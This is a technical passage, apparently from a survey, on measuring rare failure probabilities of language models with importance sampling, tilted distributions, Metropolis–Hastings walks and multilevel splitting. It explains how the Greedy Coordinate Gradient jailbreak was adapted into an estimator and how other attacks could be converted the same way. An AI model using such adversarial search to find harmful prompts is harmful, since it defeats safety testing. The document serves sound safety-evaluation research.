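A tester can limit the damage from a bad shift by drawing some of the samples from the original distribution. Hesterberg calls the result a defensive mixture:

q_mix(z) = λ p(z) + (1 − λ) q(z).

For each sample, the tester draws from p with probability λ and from q otherwise. Every sample gets the weight p(z)/q_mix(z), whichever distribution it came from. Because q_mix(z) is at least λp(z), no weight exceeds 1/λ, so the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of naive sampling. The mixture also satisfies the support condition, since it can produce anything that p can.

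Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with smaller values for estimating a small probability accurately. In his test with the normal distribution, λ = 0.1 raised the mean squared error of the tail probability by only about 10%. When the same samples were used to estimate the variable's mean, the mixture cut the mean squared error from about 16 to about 0.1. This matters for a tester who wants to estimate several quantities from one set of samples, because a shift that suits one failure can make the estimate for another very inaccurate.

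The mixture does not help the tester who missed B. With λ = 0.1, the probability of drawing a B falls slightly, from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 × 9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The mixture caps the weights at 10, but B's weight was already far below that, so the cap doesn't affect it. About 99% of runs still miss B and give an estimate near 10⁻⁷.

If the shifted distribution could not produce B at all, the mixture would make the estimate unbiased, because B could turn up in the samples from p. But 1,000 samples would include only about 100 from p, and the chance of a B among them would be less than one in ten thousand. To repair the estimate, the tester has to add a component that produces B, as in Bai and colleagues' mixtures.

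Angell and colleagues use a version of the mixture for language models that mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. This also satisfies the support condition, but it limits the weights much less tightly. Each token's ratio can be as large as 1/λ, so with λ = 0.5 the weight of a 50-token answer could in principle reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Choosing one of the two models at random for the whole answer would cap the weight at 2. But mixing at every token keeps each step of the answer closer to what the original model would write.

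### Scoring an estimator

Researchers can't check a sample's coverage from the sample alone, so they test their methods on failures whose probability they already know from another source. This reference probability has to be accurate, and estimating it by brute force takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with rates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The smallest nonzero rate such a sample can give is one in 10,000, which would be based on a single harmful answer.

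Yang and colleagues found a way to estimate μ with less computation for their simple test event, the appearance of a chosen token v. If v appears in an answer, it appears first at exactly one position. At each position up to that one, the model outputs the probability that the next token is v. Adding these probabilities along an ordinary answer, and stopping once v appears, gives a number whose expected value is exactly μ. Every answer contributes a small positive amount, even if it never contains v, and the same answers can be used to estimate μ for every token in the vocabulary.

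With 1,024,000 answers from GPT-2 Small, this method measured a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74%. The event would have appeared an average of 0.004 times in the same answers, too rarely to measure by counting. The method works because the model outputs the probability of the step that completes the event. No such probability is available for an event such as an agent deleting a database. Yang and colleagues had to count instead when measuring how often a profanity classifier flagged answers, and their reference values had errors of 15% to 18% at probabilities just under 10⁻⁴.

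A researcher can run an estimator many times and score its estimates against a reference probability. The choice of score matters a good deal. The table compares three scores that depend only on the ratio of the estimate to μ.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01μ | 0.98 | 94.4 | 2 |
| 0.1μ | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 |
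| μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10μ | 81 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100μ | 9,801 | 3.6 | 2 |

Relative squared error, (μ̂/μ − 1)², is the standard measure in statistics, and its average for an unbiased estimator is the relative variance. It is at most 1 for an underestimate but can be much larger for an overestimate. A safety test should instead penalise underestimates more, since estimating a failure probability as a hundred times too low is worse for a developer than estimating it as a hundred times too high.

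The average is also unstable. For the shift that misses B, the true average is about 81, nearly all of it from the 1% of runs in which a B appears. In 20 runs, there is an 82% chance that no B appears, and the researcher will then report about 0.81, a hundred times too low. Yang and colleagues saw this instability with the token TheNitrome, whose probability was about 10⁻¹⁰. Its estimates were the worst among the tokens they compared, widely scattered and mostly too low, but they also showed the largest improvement over naive sampling in relative squared error.

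Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing:

D = μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

It penalises underestimates far more than overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, which here means someone unsure of μ gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the values they consider possible. Wu and Hilton repeated their comparison using the squared error of the logarithm, which isn't a proper scoring rule, and reached the same conclusions about which methods worked better.

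The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, and their methods often returned zero. So before scoring, they replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution. To avoid overfitting, they scored each target using a fit that excluded it. The adjustment can still hide errors that matter in practice. If a method's estimates were always ten times too low, setting a to 10 would correct them all and give the method a perfect score, but a tester with a new failure and no reference probabilities can't make that correction. The scores are therefore a fair test of whether a method can tell more likely failures from less likely ones, but weaker evidence that its raw estimates are right.

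Yang and colleagues use the absolute log error, |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, which is the number of powers of ten between the estimate μ̂ and the true probability μ. They report its 95th percentile over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of runs came within a factor of ten of μ. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs can't get a finite score.

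This is a much looser standard than the 10% relative error that requires about 100 failures. Naive sampling meets it once the chance of seeing no failures drops to 5%, which takes about 3/μ samples. For an event with probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, Yang and colleagues put the requirement at 2.4 million samples, compared with 80 million for a relative error of 10%. A method's claimed efficiency gain over naive sampling therefore depends on the accuracy required.

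The percentile is stable because it ignores the most extreme runs. For the shift with the true proportions, it is about 0.03. For the shift that misses B, it is about 1, whether or not the researcher sees one of the runs that are ninety times too high. A method that misses 90% of the failure probability is therefore right at the limit of the factor-of-ten standard, and it would pass if B were slightly less common.

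## Shifting the inputs toward failure

A tester who can reweight a sample still has to build the shifted distribution it comes from. When a failure depends on rare inputs, the tester can give every input a score s(x), higher for inputs that seem closer to causing the failure, and raise each input's probability according to its score:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(s(x)/T).

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T sets how strongly the score affects q, and is separate from the model's own temperature, which Wu and Hilton keep at zero. The exponential is always positive, so q can produce every input that p can, as the support condition requires.

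The shifted normal distributions in Hesterberg's and Bai and colleagues' examples are tilts of this kind. With s(x) = x and T = 1/5, the tilt turns a standard normal distribution into one centred on 5. Yang and colleagues explain that in fields such as finance and manufacturing, analysts can often derive a good tilt from a mathematical model of the system, and the result may come very close to the ideal distribution q*. Language models are too complex for this kind of analysis.

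Wu and Hilton therefore take the score from the model itself. The failure they study is the model outputting one particular token t next. The natural score is the logit of t, written M_t(x), since the model outputs t exactly when that logit is the highest.

### Where the tilt comes from

The exponential form is the solution to an optimisation problem. The tester wants inputs with high scores but doesn't want to move far from p, because that can produce extreme weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved:

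KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, published a plain account of it. As ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes, the exponential tilt is the distribution that maximises

Σ q(x)s(x) − T · KL(q‖p).

To see why, call the tilt q_T. Taking the logarithm of its definition gives s(x) = T log(q_T(x)/p(x)) + T log Z. Substituting this for s(x) turns the expression into

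T log Z − T · KL(q‖q_T).

The first term is the same for every q. The second is zero when q equals q_T and negative otherwise, so the tilt q_T is the only maximum.

T sets how strongly q is penalized for moving away from p. When T is very high, q is almost the same as p, so the tester is essentially doing naive sampling. As T falls toward zero, q concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs, and sampling becomes an adversarial search for the worst prompt.

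### Choosing the temperature

Suppose a model fails only when a particular token fills both of two positions in the input. The token has probability 0.001 in each position, independently, so the failure probability μ is 10⁻⁶. If the token has s/T = 5 and all other tokens have a score of zero, the tilt multiplies the token's probability by e⁵, or about 148, before normalising. Its new probability in each position is 0.148/(0.148 + 0.999), or about 0.13, so it fills both positions about 1.7% of the time.

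A sample of 1,000 then contains about 17 failures, each with weight (0.001/0.129)², or 6 × 10⁻⁵. The relative error is about 24%. Naive sampling would need 17 million samples to match that. Halving T doubles s/T to 10 and raises the hit rate to 92%.

A lower temperature looks better here only because there is one way to fail. Suppose a second token, just as rare, also causes the failure when it fills both positions, but has half the first token's score. The two kinds of failure are equally likely in ordinary use, so μ is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows the effect of lowering T.

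| s/T of the first token | Chance of first failure | Chance of second failure | Relative error, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive sampling) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2,236% |
| 2.5 | 0.00014 | 0.000012 | 478% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.00011 | 151% |
| 7.5 | 0.40 | 0.00022 | 106% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.000041 | 247% |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 35,000% |

Lowering the temperature at first makes both failures more common. Beyond some point, the first token is sampled so often that the second rarely appears, and the error grows again even as the hit rate approaches 100%. At s/T = 10, about 96% of runs contain no failure of the second kind and give an estimate of about half the true value.

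The KL penalty doesn't protect the tester from this, because it measures the distance from p to q, while the estimate's accuracy depends on how well q matches q*. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) identifies exp(KL(q*‖q)) as the critical number of samples. Naive sampling is the case where q equals p. The penalty is then zero, but KL(q*‖p) equals log(1/μ), so the critical number is 1/μ, which is impractically large when failures are rare.

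*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives a similar case with four symmetric ways of failing. Estimates from a sampler tilted toward only one of them settled at a quarter of the true probability, while estimates from a mixture of four tilts, one toward each, stayed within two percent of the exact value.

### Tilting each token separately

Wu and Hilton's simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). Their original distributions choose every token of the input independently, with probability p_i(v) for token v in position i. ITGIS keeps the tokens independent but tilts each position:

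q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over the vocabulary.

The scores come from gradients. A token can enter the network as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the token present and 0 for the others. The gradient of M_t with respect to these lists estimates how much the target's logit would change if a different token took that position. One backward pass gives these estimates for every vocabulary item at every position, without running the model on each replacement.

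These estimates treat the model as linear, and they change with the rest of the input. ITGIS therefore defines s_i(v) as the average gradient over inputs drawn from q. The scores and q depend on each other, but a program can start with the original distribution as q, then refine the scores and q in turn.

The program draws each token x_i from its own tilted distribution q_i, runs the model on the resulting input, and weights each failure by ∏ p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i), where p_i is the token's original distribution. The weights are exact because the program can compute every factor in the product.

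ITGIS works poorly when a token's effect depends on the other tokens. ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only if the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is equally likely to be any of 1,000 words, so that they match one time in 1,000. No word makes a match more likely than any other, so a symmetric model gives them all the same average score and the tilt leaves their probabilities unchanged.

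Favouring a few words anyway would be worse. If q drew both tokens from the same ten words, the tokens would match 10% of the time, but the sample would cover only 10 of the 1,000 possible matches, so the estimate would be a hundred times too low.

### A random walk through the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the whole input with the target's logit:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

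If every matching pair raises the logit by the same amount, this distribution makes them all more likely by the same factor. But it is hard to sample from. The tokens are no longer independent, so a program can't pick them one at a time, and computing Z would require running the model on every possible input.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool in statistics, gets around this by editing an input repeatedly. It accepts or rejects each edit in such a way that, over a long enough run, the program visits inputs in proportion to q. In MHIS the steps are:

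1. Start with an input x drawn from the original distribution.
2. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient of M_t with respect to the token there.
3. Draw a replacement, favouring tokens that the gradient predicts will raise the logit. Call the edited input x′ and the probability of suggesting it φ(x′|x).
4. Run the model on x′ and compute the probability φ(x|x′) of suggesting the opposite edit from there.
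5. Accept the edit with probability min(1, [q(x′)φ(x|x′)] / [q(x)φ(x′|x)]). Otherwise keep x. Then repeat from step 2.

Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x) and cancels, so the walk can run without computing it. The φ terms correct for the gradient making some proposals more likely than others. If the program often proposes changing x into x′ but rarely the reverse, it accepts the change less often.

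Successive inputs differ by at most one token, so a long walk may be equivalent to far fewer independent samples than it has steps. It can also stay among similar inputs and never reach another kind of failure.

The tester needs Z after all when turning the failures into a probability, because each one has the weight

p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T).

Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove Z, but Hesterberg advises against that for small probabilities. The tester can instead estimate Z separately. Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over the original distribution, and the share of Z that comes from failing inputs equals the hit rate under q. In the example with one rare token, that share is 1.7% at s/T = 5, so ordinary samples would give a good estimate of Z. At s/T = 10 the share is 92%, and an ordinary sample would almost certainly miss the failing inputs that contribute it, so estimating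 Z would itself be a rare-event problem.

### Turning an attack into an estimator

ARC adapted the edits in MHIS from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreak attack. The attack uses the same kind of gradient to find promising replacement tokens, but it tries to improve the prompt at every step because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The tester can't include the attack's final prompt in a weighted average because they don't know how likely the attack was to produce it.

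The conversion requires the program to choose each edit at random, with probabilities it can compute for both the edit and its reversal, and to sometimes reject an edit that would raise the score. These changes make the walk settle into a known distribution instead of climbing to the nearest bad prompt. Lowering T toward zero makes the method very similar to the original attack.

Testers can convert other attacks the same way. If a language model writes attack prompts from scratch, the tester can compute the weights directly from the model's token probabilities. But if the model rewrites a prompt over several rounds and submits only the last draft, q(x) is a sum over every series of earlier drafts that could have led to that one, and there are far too many of these to compute.

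A tester could instead use each rewrite as the proposed edit in a Metropolis–Hastings walk. This requires the attacking model to see only the current draft, so that the tester can compute the probabilities of rewriting x into x′ and x′ back into x. If the attacker almost never undoes its own improvements, the acceptance probability will often be tiny, so the walk will hardly move and may be useless in practice even though the method is correct.

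The tester also needs to know p(x) for every prompt, at least up to a constant factor. Wu and Hilton know p(x) because they specified the original distribution. For more realistic inputs, ARC suggests defining p as the output distribution of a separate generative model.

### Results on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested both methods on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models have one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions include the screamed text in capitals, strings of hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending with a colon, and English words in random order.

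For each distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, estimated from the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs mentioned earlier. Each method had a budget equivalent to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, naive sampling has roughly an even chance of seeing a 10⁻⁵ event and about one chance in 15,000 of seeing a 10⁻⁹ event.

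After the fitted correction, ITGIS and MHIS both had lower Itakura–Saito loss than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The weaker of those two barely beat the best constant guess. Naive sampling is roughly equivalent to that constant guess once the correction replaces its estimates of zero.

ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and depending more on interactions between tokens. This is plausible and fits the matching-words example. But three model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the results also varied a good deal between input distributions.

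A later study on the same benchmark makes these results less impressive. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, plotted the estimates against the true probabilities and found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because none of the inputs they sampled produced those tokens. The fitted correction partly hides these failures by replacing every zero with the same reasonable estimate.

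Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a loss that needs no correction because it stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the two-layer model, under a loss that treats over- and underestimates about equally, their own estimator tied with the better activation method and beat ITGIS and MHIS. This order appears to differ from Wu and Hilton's ranking, which therefore seems to depend partly on the correction.

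### A faster walk

Every step of MHIS takes a full forward and backward pass through the model, even if the program then rejects the edit. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues use a technique called delayed acceptance, which adds a test that takes less compute before the full pass. The program uses gradient information to screen each suggested token and rejects the poor ones without running the model on them. The remaining edits go through the usual acceptance test.

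On the one-layer model, with a sample of 350 reference probabilities, the change reduced running time by 16.4% at similar accuracy, which allows about 20% more steps in the same time. The two- and four-layer models also ran faster.

On GPT-2, which is larger than these models but still small by current standards, both the original method and the faster one gave estimates far from the reference probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹ and a fixed budget of 2¹⁶ calls, the walk rarely reached a failing input. If so, the method would need a much better way of finding failures, which a 16% saving does not provide.

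### Independent tokens and single-token failures

Treating tokens as independent simplifies the mathematics but produces strange inputs. All the inputs from one distribution have the same length, and the English ones are lists of unrelated words. ITGIS requires independent tokens. MHIS could in principle use a generative model as its original distribution, but then changing one token would alter the probabilities of all later tokens, and good edits would be harder to sample.

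Restricting the failure to one output token is an even larger simplification. ARC concedes that a developer worried about a particular token could block it with a filter. The failures people worry about usually involve long answers or a series of actions in the outside world.

A judge model can bring some of these back into the same form. For example, to measure how often a model writes buggy code, a tester could ask GPT-4 whether the code contains a bug and count the answer YES as a failure. The logit of YES could serve as the score. The gradient of this score would be harder to compute, because it would have to pass back through the code, which the first model wrote by choosing discrete tokens.

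ARC describes both of its importance-sampling methods as relatively simple and says that more advanced samplers might have performed better. It didn't try adaptive multilevel splitting, for example, which moves a population of inputs toward the failure through a series of easier thresholds. That method would still have to find a failing input.

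## Reaching rare failures in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting, the sampler ARC didn't try, replaces the search for one very rare event with a series of searches for events that are only fairly rare. The tester needs a progress score s(x), a number that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure and reaches a known final value when the model fails. For thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K is that final value,

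μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Each factor is the chance that an input past one threshold is also past the next. Six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million, and a sample of 1,000 inputs is enough to estimate each one.

### One in a million in six stages

With 1,000 samples per stage, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution and score them.
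2. Set the threshold at the score that the best 100 reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Give each copy a series of small random edits, rejecting any edit that takes its score below the threshold.
5. Score the results and return to step 2. Stop when the threshold reaches the failure value.
6. Multiply together the fractions that survived each stage.

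The edits are Metropolis–Hastings steps, as in MHIS, so after enough of them the copies are spread over the inputs above the threshold in proportion to their original probabilities. Without the edits, the new sample would contain about ten copies of each of 100 old inputs, and the search could never find an input scoring higher than the best one in the first draw.

Measuring a fraction of one in ten with 1,000 independent samples gives a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The squared errors roughly add when the fractions are multiplied, so six stages give 0.054, or a relative error of about 23%. Naive sampling needs 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or roughly 2 × 10⁷ samples, to match that accuracy. For a failure a thousand times rarer, splitting needs three more stages and its relative error rises to 28%, while naive sampling would need more than 10¹⁰ samples.

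The edits also require model runs. With 100 edits per copy, the five rounds of editing take 500,000 runs, still 37 times fewer than naive sampling. With 1,000 edits per copy, they take only about four times fewer. The 23% is also a best case, because copies of the same parent remain similar until after many edits, and similar samples carry less information than independent ones.

Splitting needs no separate importance weights. Each stage samples from the original distribution restricted to inputs above the threshold, so p/q equals the probability of passing that threshold for every sampled input. After the last stage, the restricted distribution is the ideal q*. The tester can sample approximately from q* without knowing μ in advance, because the earlier stages have estimated it.

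### From images to prompts

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to image classifiers to estimate how often a small random change to an image's pixels would change the label. Their progress score was the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the right one. The score reaches zero when the classifier makes a mistake.

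They also tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established which of 500 properties the network could violate. For eight of the 172 violable properties, 10¹⁰ naive samples contained no violation. Splitting with 10,000 samples per stage found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds instead of three minutes. If a failure is impossible, the thresholds would keep rising without ever reaching the final value, so the program stops and reports zero once the running product falls below a chosen minimum. It correctly reported zero for the other 328 properties.

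On a larger image classifier with about two million parameters, the estimates from splitting agreed with those from naive sampling wherever naive sampling produced enough failures to count. Webb and colleagues explain that the splitting estimate is unbiased if the edits sample perfectly and the score varies continuously. In practice, keeping too large a fraction of the samples at each stage introduced some bias, and images with more pixels needed more edits.

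Prompts are harder to change slightly than images, because changing one word can alter a prompt completely. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by editing a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed rule converts into a prompt of 40 tokens. The method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. In one test, the failure is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, and the progress score is the reply's length.

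For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. The estimate was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,700 replies. Direct sampling would find about one failure in that many replies. In four cases with more common failures, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The estimates for rarer failures have not been checked this way. Ties are another source of error, because RareTrap counts each completed stage as exactly one tenth even if several replies have the same length as the threshold. The probabilities are for these constructed prompts, which are very different from what users type.

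### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), works with a model's activations instead of editing text. It addresses Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often a model's next token is a particular token t. The logits depend only on the last layer's activations, a list of 512 numbers in the test models, so the tester can estimate how often those activations fall in the region where t has the highest logit. The tester can move through the activation space in steps as small as they like.

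The program first runs 65,536 inputs from the original distribution through the model and stores the activations. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, then fits a distribution π to them. In π, each coordinate is independent and follows a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution.

Splitting then starts with 2,000 of the stored activations. The progress score is the logit of t minus the highest other logit, so a point becomes a failure at zero. Each threshold is the 0.6 quantile of the current scores, which leaves about 40% of the points. After copying the survivors, the program moves each point u for 900 steps, proposing

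u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is random normal noise. It rejects any step that goes below the threshold and applies the Metropolis–Hastings test to the rest. Unlike the gradient in MHIS, this one pulls points back toward typical activations, and the rising thresholds push them toward failure.

At this survival rate, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages, and the estimate has an ideal relative error of about 13%. Repeated runs for the same token agreed closely, with a typical spread of at most 0.1 powers of ten. But the average error varied from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten depending on the model and the inputs. Averaging more runs would barely reduce these errors.

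Most of the problem seems to come from the fitted distribution, π. Even with perfect sampling, GA-AMLS gives an unbiased estimate only of the probability under π, which may differ from the probability under real inputs. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu found that 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with their standard Student-t distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

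### A loss that can score a zero

Where Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates before scoring them, Parulekar and Liu change the loss instead. For a true probability μ and an estimate μ̂, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

D = μ^(α−2) ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to μ̂.

The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when μ̂ is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With α = 2 and no shift, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both give a loss of about 3. An optional weight makes the rarest tokens count more.

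The table shows losses averaged over the eight input distributions. QLD is Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the better of the two activation methods in Wu and Hilton's comparison.

| Layers | ITGIS, α = 1.5 | MHIS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
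| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

The near tie on the two-layer model comes entirely from the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, GA-AMLS averages about 19 and QLD about 52. At α = 2 the order reverses on all three models, because QLD tends to overestimate and GA-AMLS occasionally underestimates by a huge factor. A developer who mainly fears missing a dangerous failure has reason to prefer QLD, even though its typical error is larger.

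ITGIS and MHIS often return zero, so their scores depend a good deal on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, a zero estimate adds a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD is much less sensitive to ε, but it depends on how rare the token is. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models even at α = 1.5.

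GA-AMLS also used more computing time than the other methods, taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token, and three to seven times as long as the two importance-sampling methods.

### Reallocating unfinished answers

When the prompt is fixed and the randomness lies in the answer, the tester can stop partway through the writing and decide which answers to continue. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a method from molecular simulation. The original model writes every token, and the program only changes how many copies of each unfinished answer it continues:

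1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each answer by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
4. Give each group roughly the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its current answers with probability proportional to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
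5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose ten of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, and one in a thousand continuations of those ten fails. Continuing all 1,000 answers once would produce 0.01 failures from the dangerous group on average. After reallocation, the group has 500 copies, each with weight 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and produces 0.5 failures on average. The group's expected contribution to the estimate is 10⁻⁵ either way, but the program now has a reasonable chance of producing a failure.

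The estimate is unbiased even if the program chooses the groups badly. To prove this, Liu and colleagues assign each unfinished answer a value, the chance that it will end in failure. Extending an answer with the original model doesn't change its expected value, and drawing copies within a group doesn't change the expected total of weight times value. The total starts at μ, so its expectation at the end is also μ. The proof requires that every occupied group keep at least one place and that the grouping and allocation rules use only information available so far.

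Grouping dissimilar answers together makes the estimate noisier. For each group, a reallocation adds W²V/n to the estimate's variance, where W is the group's total weight, n its number of places and V the variance of the answers' values within it. A good progress score therefore only has to group answers with similar prospects, not predict their actual chance of failure.

Liu and colleagues first cluster the answers on the model's internal activations, then switch to the failure detector's score later. The score is less useful early on because it measures how harmful the text already is, and the first few words of a harmful answer often look innocent. The activations may contain earlier signs of where the text is going.

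They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, using a toxicity classifier as the detector. One prompt had a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each run was limited to 14,336 samples. With the best combined score, a run was equivalent to naive sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. The equivalent was only 0.38 times as many with the detector's score alone and 0.18 times as many with random groups, where 91% of runs returned zero.

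A factor of two is a modest gain, and the standard deviation of the best version was still larger than the probability being estimated. But the best version returned zero in only about 3% of runs, compared with an expected 84% for naive sampling. The average estimate was within 4.2% of the reference, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the reference was based on only 13 failures in about a million samples.

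The baselines were Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which both learn a shifted distribution that favours failures. On this prompt, their estimates varied more between runs than estimates from naive sampling would with the same number of samples.

With Llama-3.1-8B and requests from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, the combined score came closer to the reference than either baseline in all three reported categories. Its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But these failures weren't very rare. In the first category, 2.6% of ordinary answers were harmful, so naive sampling with the same budget of 1,024 samples would find about 27 failures and have an error of about 19%. Liu and colleagues also ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B.

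Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the run. In another TinyStories test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. The estimate from one version of Weighted Ensemble was off by 1.2%, while those from the two baselines were about 60% too low. The baselines' samples were concentrated on failures under the old definition and included too few of the answers that the new one added.

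Using the activations requires access to the model's internals. A tester without that access could group the answers by the detector's score instead, but this can do worse than naive sampling, as it did with the TinyStories prompt.

### Rewriting finished answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with complete answers. Their program cuts an answer y at a random point and has the original model write a new ending, giving y′. It accepts the new answer with probability

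min(1, exp((s(y′) − s(y))/T)).

Over a long run, the answers follow the exponential tilt p(y)exp(s(y)/T)/Z. The model's token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the tester needs only the text and its score. The program runs through ten strengths of tilt, from weak to strong, starting each where the last one ended. A procedure called MBAR then combines all the samples and estimates the ten values of Z together.

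The test model was TinyStories-8M, and one score was a readability index that estimates how old a reader must be to understand a text. The method generated about 4 × 10⁸ tokens, as many as 4.2 million ordinary answers would take, and measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Many of the hardest texts to read were a syllable repeated dozens of times. Once the repetition had started, the model assigned a fairly high probability to continuing it.

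Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each run and any tilt where parallel runs disagreed too much. They compared the full results with those from half as many steps. In the far tails, some estimates changed by nearly as much as their value, so those figures are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

### Losing a route to failure

All these methods depend on a score that rises before the failure. A detector that returns only 0 or 1 can't guide them. Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smoother substitute when the property of interest is almost always zero. A score can also rise steadily along one route to failure and stay flat along another.

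The earlier model has two kinds of failure, A with probability 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the score rises gradually as inputs approach A but stays ordinary near B until an input fails, the first threshold removes most of the inputs that a few edits might have turned into B failures. Later thresholds remove the rest, leaving only inputs that lead to A. Further edits can't easily turn these into B failures, because the inputs in between score too low and the program rejects them.

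With 1,000 samples per stage, the tester usually ends up with a full population of failures and an estimate near 10⁻⁷, ten times too low. In about one run in 1,100, the first draw includes a B. That input passes every threshold, its copies take over the population, and the estimate comes out near 10⁻³. As with the shifted distribution that missed B, the average over all runs is still about 10⁻⁶, but few testers would see a run in which the problem showed up.

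Weighted Ensemble gives some protection because it never empties a low-scoring group. In the example with 990 ordinary answers, half the places still go to the ordinary group. But each of those answers has a weight of about 0.002, so one unexpected failure among them would dominate the estimate, and most runs might contain no such failure.

A tester who has a failing answer from another source can check whether the program would have kept it using the current score. They can cut the answer at each point where the program reallocates its samples, score each unfinished version, and compare it with the other answers at the same point. If the early versions fall into the largest ordinary group, the program would probably have dropped them, and the tester needs a different score for that kind of failure.

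## Learning where an agent fails from weaker agents

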